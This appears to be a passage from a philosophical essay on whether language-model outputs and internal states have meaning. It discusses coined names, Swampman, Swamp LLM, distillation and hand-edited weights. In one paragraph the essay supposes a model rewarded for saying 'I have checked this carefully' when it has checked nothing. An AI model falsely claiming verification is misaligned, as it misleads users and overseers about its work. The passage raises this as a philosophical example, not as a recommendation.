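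Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also start from externalism, but they think philosophers have built accidental features of human beings into it. Kripke's chain begins when someone names a thing, often in a ceremony like a baptism, and continues through conversations. A machine might be linked to the world in a way that fixes reference without naming ceremonies or conversations. Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program that rates borrowers. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and this history connects its output with credit risk.

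Cappelen and Dever propose deciding how far to adapt a theory of content by choosing the version that gives interpreters the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object that this is too generous. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak before rain, and the croak happened to sound like the English word "rain". We could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not be speaking English. Cappelen and Dever might answer that their principle is for choosing between whole theories of content, not for interpreting single noises. Millikan's theory handles the case more simply, because the croak isn't a copy of the English word.

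### A name that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using the new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had used it for him before, the name can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

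They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names, so that even the things named are new.

They consider four ways in which people might still supply the reference, and find problems with all of them:

- *Human feedback in training.* They expect that models without it could coin names nearly as well.
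- *The developers' intentions.* Two teams might build the same model, one to talk with people and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could coin a meaningful name.
- *The user's intentions.* A program that generates random prompts might produce this request by chance, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- *The reader's interpretation.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but it runs into the croaking frog.

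Their preferred solution is that the model itself intends the name to refer. They base this on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular mechanism inside the system. They conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have such states, though they admit some sympathy for the alternative that the names don't refer.

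The other accounts of "Robespierre" also have trouble with "Marion Starlight". A causal chain runs from Robespierre through the training text to the new sentences, but the name has no earlier uses, and on the standard view someone has to start a chain with an intention. In Evans's terms, there is no shared practice yet for the model to join. Evans's account may do better with the picture. The model has the drawing in its input and can examine it and add information about it, so it is not clear why the model should be only a consumer of the names in that case. Baggio and Murphy can say that the passage is about Robespierre and that readers do the referring. Cappelen and Dever's principle favours a theory on which the name refers to him, if readers learn more about him that way.

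Millikan's theory suggests another answer, which is that a new name, like a bee's new dance, might have a derived function. The name would get this function from the convention of introducing a name along with facts about its bearer. That convention has a long history of helping readers keep track of one person through a text, so "Marion Starlight" would have the function of helping readers do that in this text.

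The convention doesn't determine who the person is, though. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the same purge, so the description fits him fairly well too. When a human writer invents an alias, her intention determines which man it refers to. In a model, the reference might depend on which man's stored information the model used to write the text. Researchers could look for an internal pattern for Robespierre and replace it with one for Saint-Just, as they replaced Texas with California, and see whether the facts in the text change to match. If they do, the coined name refers to whoever the internal pattern is about. But then its reference depends on an internal state with content, which Grindrod hoped to do without. His argument therefore works well for words that people have already used, but less well for words the model introduces.

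### Phrases that spread from machines

A coined word can acquire its own lineage. Suppose a model calls some common programming mistake a "ghost call". A few programmers find the term useful and repeat it to colleagues, who understand what to look for, and later models learn the term from what they write. On Millikan's theory, "ghost call" now has a public function, regardless of what happened in the first model. It also refers to something, the programming mistake, unlike the letters that language models settled on in the naming game.

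The model could also become a sender in Millikan's full sense, rather than just making use of other people's cooperation. This would happen if developers kept rewarding it for using phrases that help readers find mistakes, because the model's habit of writing "ghost call" and the readers' habit of responding to it would then sustain each other. Grindrod allows for something like this, since he thinks even a consumer of names could change a practice if it had enough influence.

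The meaning of such a phrase would depend on which reactions made it spread. Readers may give higher ratings to answers that include "I have checked this carefully", whether or not the model has checked anything. At first the phrase would have its ordinary English meaning, and it would be false in every answer the model had not checked. The false uses could survive, like the displays of low-quality males, as long as readers gained enough from the true ones to keep paying attention. But if readers stopped relying on the phrase and merely went on liking it, it could become a politeness, like "Dear" in a letter to a stranger, and it would then no longer be false when the model had not checked its answer.

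## Whether the history is really necessary

The same phrase from a model can mean something this year and be an empty politeness later, because its meaning depends on how people have used it. Teleosemantics treats states inside animals and machines in much the same way. It implies that two systems could be exactly alike today and still represent different things because they have different pasts, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

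### Davidson's Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body breaks up into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. In the passage Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, the replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson believed that this Swampman had no thoughts. It couldn't even recognise his friends, because it had never met them.

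On the selected-effects theory, Swampman's organs have no functions, because nothing selected them or their ancestors. If representation depends on functions, his brain states represent nothing, and when he looks at a boiling kettle and says it is boiling, he is neither right nor wrong. Most people's first reaction, however, is that he is obviously right.

Consciousness makes the verdict even harder to accept. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman has an experience of red when he looks at a stop sign, and it seems to him that something is red. But if something seems red to him, he already seems to be representing it as red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dretske denied that experience depends only on a person's present physical state, while Neander and Papineau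 hold that a being could be conscious without representing anything. The difficulty doesn't arise for a duplicate of a machine that has no experiences.

Neander also tries to explain away the first reaction. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a history of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from intricate structure. Swampman is the one imaginary case in which the inference fails.

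Millikan and Neander compare their theory to the discovery that water is H2O. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water without H2O, but that was never possible. Similarly, they say, we can imagine that Swampman has thoughts, but he couldn't have any because he has no history. Biology already has kinds that depend on history, such as offspring. A perfect replica of someone's daughter, formed by chance, would not be that person's offspring.

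Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says this wouldn't matter, because teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where Swampman doesn't exist. Peter Schulte objects that even the possibility of such thoughts conflicts with the aim of reducing representation to selection. Papineau's reply also helps less with machines, because if engineers built a system with all the right parts and no relevant history, he couldn't dismiss it as imaginary.

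Shea's view makes the verdict easier to accept. Landau and Keren report that he agrees Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks Swampman would acquire them by learning from feedback. Suppose Swampman reaches for a cup, gets coffee and, partly because of that success, reaches the same way the next day. The state that guided his hand now has a record of success. His states "about" quarks would presumably take longer to acquire content.

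This reply requires that learning can create functions by itself. If learned states derive their functions only from a learning mechanism that evolution selected, Swampman's learned states have no functions, because evolution didn't select his mechanism. Garson and Papineau's view of addiction suggests a way round this, since they think a selection process can create functions even if the process itself has no function.

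### Trained weights reached by chance

Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a similar case for language models, which they call Swamp LLM. Developers train one model, M1, in the normal way. They give a second model, M2, random weights and no training, and by coincidence every weight matches M1's. The two models give identical answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only M1's states can be about the world.

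Their first reason is that M2 has no causal connection with the world, since no text written by people who had dealt with the world shaped its weights. Their second is that M2 has no history of selection or learning, so its states have no functions, and nothing determines whether an output counts as a success or a failure. If M2 writes that uranium is denser than lead, a reader can call the sentence true, but only by reading it as English.

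They add that even a little fine-tuning would begin to give M2's states functions. But the mathematics of training suggests that this could be slower than it sounds. In the one-weight network with error (w − 3)², if w starts at exactly 3, the derivative is zero and training leaves w unchanged. Reward training that compares several answers likewise changes nothing when they are all correct. A model that was already perfect would therefore finish training with the same weights, and it is doubtful that training would have selected anything.

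One could answer that training now holds w in place, because it would correct any disturbance to w. Natural selection preserves hearts in a similar way, but it actually removes harmful mutations rather than just being disposed to remove them. In practice, training on random batches of data pushes weights slightly off and pulls them back, so a real M2 would soon have a history of correction. It would probably acquire functions first on the tasks it still got wrong.

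In a second case, Lucky Pre-Training, M1 goes through pre-training and post-training. M2 goes through pre-training only, but by coincidence ends up with M1's weights. Because M2 has learned from human text, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the result depends on whether pre-training alone can give states functions that involve the world. If it can, some of M2's states are about the world. M2's states still lack any content that the same states in M1 owe to post-training.

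One of two identical states could then be true and the other false. If Poland had moved its capital to Kraków and nobody had written about the move yet, the state behind the answer "Warsaw" could be false in M1, where it is about the capital, and true in M2, where it is only about what people write.

Hundertmark (2023) notes in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that several philosophers reject historical theories because contents that depend on the past seem to have no causal or explanatory power. Such contents make no difference to what either model writes next, but they do make a difference to why the model writes it. Suppose both models say that Canberra is Australia's capital, although most of the pre-training text favoured Sydney. M1 is right because wrong answers lost it rewards, whereas M2 is right by luck. An engineer who wanted another model like M2 would have no method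 to copy.

### Copied, distilled and edited models

No random draw will ever produce a trained language model, but developers copy such models' weights every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson and that their resemblance is pure coincidence. A copied model has its weights because the original had them, so Swampman is no guide to these copies.

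Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to this case when they say that a system built around a finished language model inherits that model's connection with the world. Applying the main theories of function to copying, imitation and editing takes some inference, and their defenders might not accept all the results:

| What a function requires | Weights copied exactly | A new model trained on another's answers | Weights edited by hand |
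|---|---|---|---|
| Success and copying (Millikan, Kingsbury) | functions carry over | no functions until developers copy the new model for its success | no function for the edit until developers copy the edited model for its success |
| Outlasting competitors (Garson and Papineau) | functions carry over if copying counts as lasting | new functions from its own training | no function for the edit until further training keeps it |
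| Stabilisation or design (Shea) | functions carry over | new functions from its own training | a function by design |

Under the strictest theory, functions require copying. A single training run involves no copying, so the first trained model has no functions. Later copies can have them, because developers made those copies after earlier ones had proved useful. The thousandth copy would then represent things that the first model did not, although their weights are the same. This seems to be a reason to doubt the copying requirement.

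Garson and Papineau's theory has the opposite problem. Read literally, it denies that the copy's signals have meaning, because the copy's parts never competed with anything. But no heart alive today competed with the ancestral hearts that gave it its function. Developers also routinely move weights between chips and disks, and it would be strange if a model's signals lost their meaning whenever the original file was deleted.

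In *distillation*, developers train a new model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights. It has its own history, in which success meant matching the teacher. As with human raters, training can favour a state that reproduces the teacher's mistakes over one that tracks the facts. But many raters may make different mistakes, whereas a single teacher can repeat the same one every time. The student's states are therefore more likely to be about the teacher's answers, even if the teacher's states are about the world.

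Developers can change this by checking the answers first. Suppose the teacher writes 100 programs, the developers run them, and only the 70 that work go into the student's training data. Each training step still rewards the student only for matching text. But a program that crashed wouldn't be in the data, so the fact that the programs work helps explain what the student learned. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any text that somebody checked before publishing it.

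Suppose an engineer edits some of a model's weights by hand so that it answers "Kraków". Training didn't select the new values. On Shea's theory, the engineer's design can take the place of a history of selection, but the edit then gets its function from her purposes, as the parts of a thermostat get theirs from their designer's. The unedited components that use the resulting state still have their own functions. On a theory based only on receivers, this may be enough to make the state mean that Kraków is the capital, much as changing a disc inside the Othello network produced a state that stood for a different board. Millikan's theory also requires a sender with the right function, which the edited part doesn't have at first. If developers test several edits and keep the one that works, the edit starts to acquire a history of selection.

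### Functions without a past

Some philosophers keep the link between content and function but base functions on what a system can do now. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation. A regulating system registers whether it has reached a goal state, feeds the result back into itself, and acts to reduce any difference between its current state and the goal. On his theory, a toad's brain state represents prey if the toad's brain regulates that state to correspond to the presence of prey.

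Swampman's internal states would have content from the start on either theory. But a language model has no fitness in the biological sense, so Nanay's theory seems to exclude it. Schroeder's theory might include a self-correcting robot, but a model with fixed weights often can't change an internal state that doesn't match the world.

Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma because they rely on *dispositions*, which are tendencies to behave a certain way in certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. A knight in armour, however, isn't vulnerable while he wears it. So for any disposition, we have to ask whether to count the actual surroundings, as with the armour, or set them aside, as with the cling film.

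If a state's content depends on the actual surroundings, the state can lose its content too easily. In total darkness, a person's visual system can't correct its states to match the objects around it. On Schroeder's theory, those states would then represent nothing, although people can have visual hallucinations in the dark. Similarly, an animal in a zoo that breeds its animals artificially might do nothing that contributes to its fitness. On Nanay's theory, the states that guide its movements would then have no content. Nanay uses these states to distinguish actions from mere movements, so the animal could no longer act.

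If we set the actual surroundings aside, we need to know which conditions are standard. Hundertmark says they are those in which the eyes, nerves, muscles and environment all work together as designed. For an organism, what counts as designed plausibly depends on past selection, so this answer still relies on history.

Shea's toy robot, which works out its position from the brightness of a lamp, shows the difficulty for machines. If someone switches off the lamp, the robot can no longer correct the register that tracks its position. The register should now be wrong, but if what it represents depends on the robot's actual surroundings, it represents nothing and can't be wrong. If what it represents depends only on standard conditions, something has to make it standard for the lamp to be on. Standard can't just mean usual, because the robot might spend most of its time in the dark. The obvious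 answer is that the robot was built, or learned to navigate, with the lamp on.

The first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for theories based only on what one individual can do now. The second half is less conclusive, because Hundertmark claims only that history is the most plausible source of standard conditions. He thinks the best way to avoid the dilemma is to assign functions to types of part rather than to individual parts. Gualtiero Piccinini does this by basing functions on a type's regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. A blindfolded person's visual system can then keep its function because such systems usually help people. But it is hard to say which type Swampman's parts belong to without mentioning where they came from, so the original problem may return.

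### Correcting future errors and staying in existence

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) explains content by the direction of learning rather than its history. On this theory, a representation's content is whatever a predictive learning system reliably tends to make it carry better information about as the system responds to its errors.

Suppose a child has a state that responds to both apples and wax fruit. She bites a wax apple, is surprised, and gets better at telling the two apart. On Buckner's account, her state was about apples even when she bit the wax, because her corrections were leading it to track apples more closely. Buckner thinks this account handles error better than Dretske's theory does. If Dretske requires a perfect correlation during learning, his theory doesn't allow for mistakes in that period. If he accepts weaker correlations, a bird's state may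 correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and it is unclear which of these the state is about.

Pre-training a language model also consists of correcting prediction errors, but Buckner bases content on the agent's *own* ability to detect that it has gone wrong. In pre-training, a procedure outside the network detects the errors, and once training ends nothing corrects the model's lasting states. A model that runs a program it has written, reads the error message and revises its plan comes closer to meeting Buckner's condition, at least until the session ends. On this theory, M1 and its chance duplicate are on a par, because each has forward-looking contents if and only if it can go on correcting itself.

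Hundertmark's dilemma seems to apply here too. A child shut in a dark room isn't getting any better at recognising apples, and we would need to say why the dark room doesn't count. Buckner's theory also need not replace history everywhere. He suggests that natural selection and simple conditioning may produce more basic kinds of content, and that animals that learn more flexibly have the forward-looking kind as well.

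Buckner names Mark Bickhard as a forerunner in stressing error correction. Bickhard bases functions on self-maintenance. Some systems, including living things, last only as long as they keep doing something to sustain themselves, and on his view a part has a function if it helps the system do this. Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat, because he would die without it.

Most current machines would have no functions of this kind. People supply a language model's electricity and replace its broken chips, and the model doesn't fall apart when it makes a false statement. Good answers may lead a company to keep the model running, but the company still does the maintenance. Even a robot that finds its own charger is a doubtful case. If it doesn't reach the charger, it stops, but someone can recharge it a year later, whereas nobody can revive an animal that starved. Dennett's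 robot, which has to keep itself going for centuries, is a better candidate, especially if it can repair itself.

### Whether looking optimised is enough

In his post *Teleosemantics!*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski sets out a version of teleosemantics that doesn't depend on biology. He proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map is about a territory, and not the other way round, because mapmakers change the map to fit the territory. On this view, it doesn't matter whether evolution, a person or gradient descent does the optimising.

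Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process actually optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it is good at some purpose, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming a desire to win. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense, but Demski is comfortable saying that they have meaning.

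James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that this is no longer teleosemantics, because the content doesn't depend on the optimisation that the system has undergone. Demski concedes that Diacoumis is probably right about how philosophers have used the word, but thinks the central insight survives. He treats the structural and historical senses as a choice, and each has a drawback. Randomly moving gas particles must at some moment have spelled out "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe, and the structural sense makes that pattern meaningful. The historical sense avoids this result, but it also makes Swampman's first thoughts meaningless.

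Some readers of the post replied that whoever invented Swampman did optimise him. Most chance arrangements of a human brain would produce nonsense, and the philosopher picks one that makes sense. The same is true of Swamp LLM, since even a network with only 1,000 weights, each with 65,536 possible values, has about 10^4,816 possible settings, and nearly all of them are useless. But imagining a good setting isn't the same as selecting it. If a laboratory drew random weights until a network passed a test, that would be a history of selection, though a very short one.

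Diacoumis would rather not attribute meaning to the gas. He suggests that a state has content if it plays the right causal role between a producer and a consumer, whether or not anything ever optimised them. The gas has no producer or consumer, but Swampman has both, and so does Swamp LLM, whose later layers use the states of earlier ones exactly as M1's do.

However, a causal role doesn't include a standard of success. Imagine that a sender and a receiver form by chance, and the receiver's act doesn't match the state of the world nine times in ten. We can describe everything the pair does without settling whether it is bad at matching acts to states or good at mismatching them. Demski's structural test would favour the second description, because that description predicts the pair's behaviour better. For the same reason, the test will tend to miss any system that is usually wrong. A history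 of rewards for matching would settle the question. Diacoumis could say that Swampman's states are right or wrong by the standards of the people he resembles, and that M2's are right or wrong by M1's. But those standards come from the histories of the people and of M1, so if nobody had trained M1, there would be no standard for M2's states.
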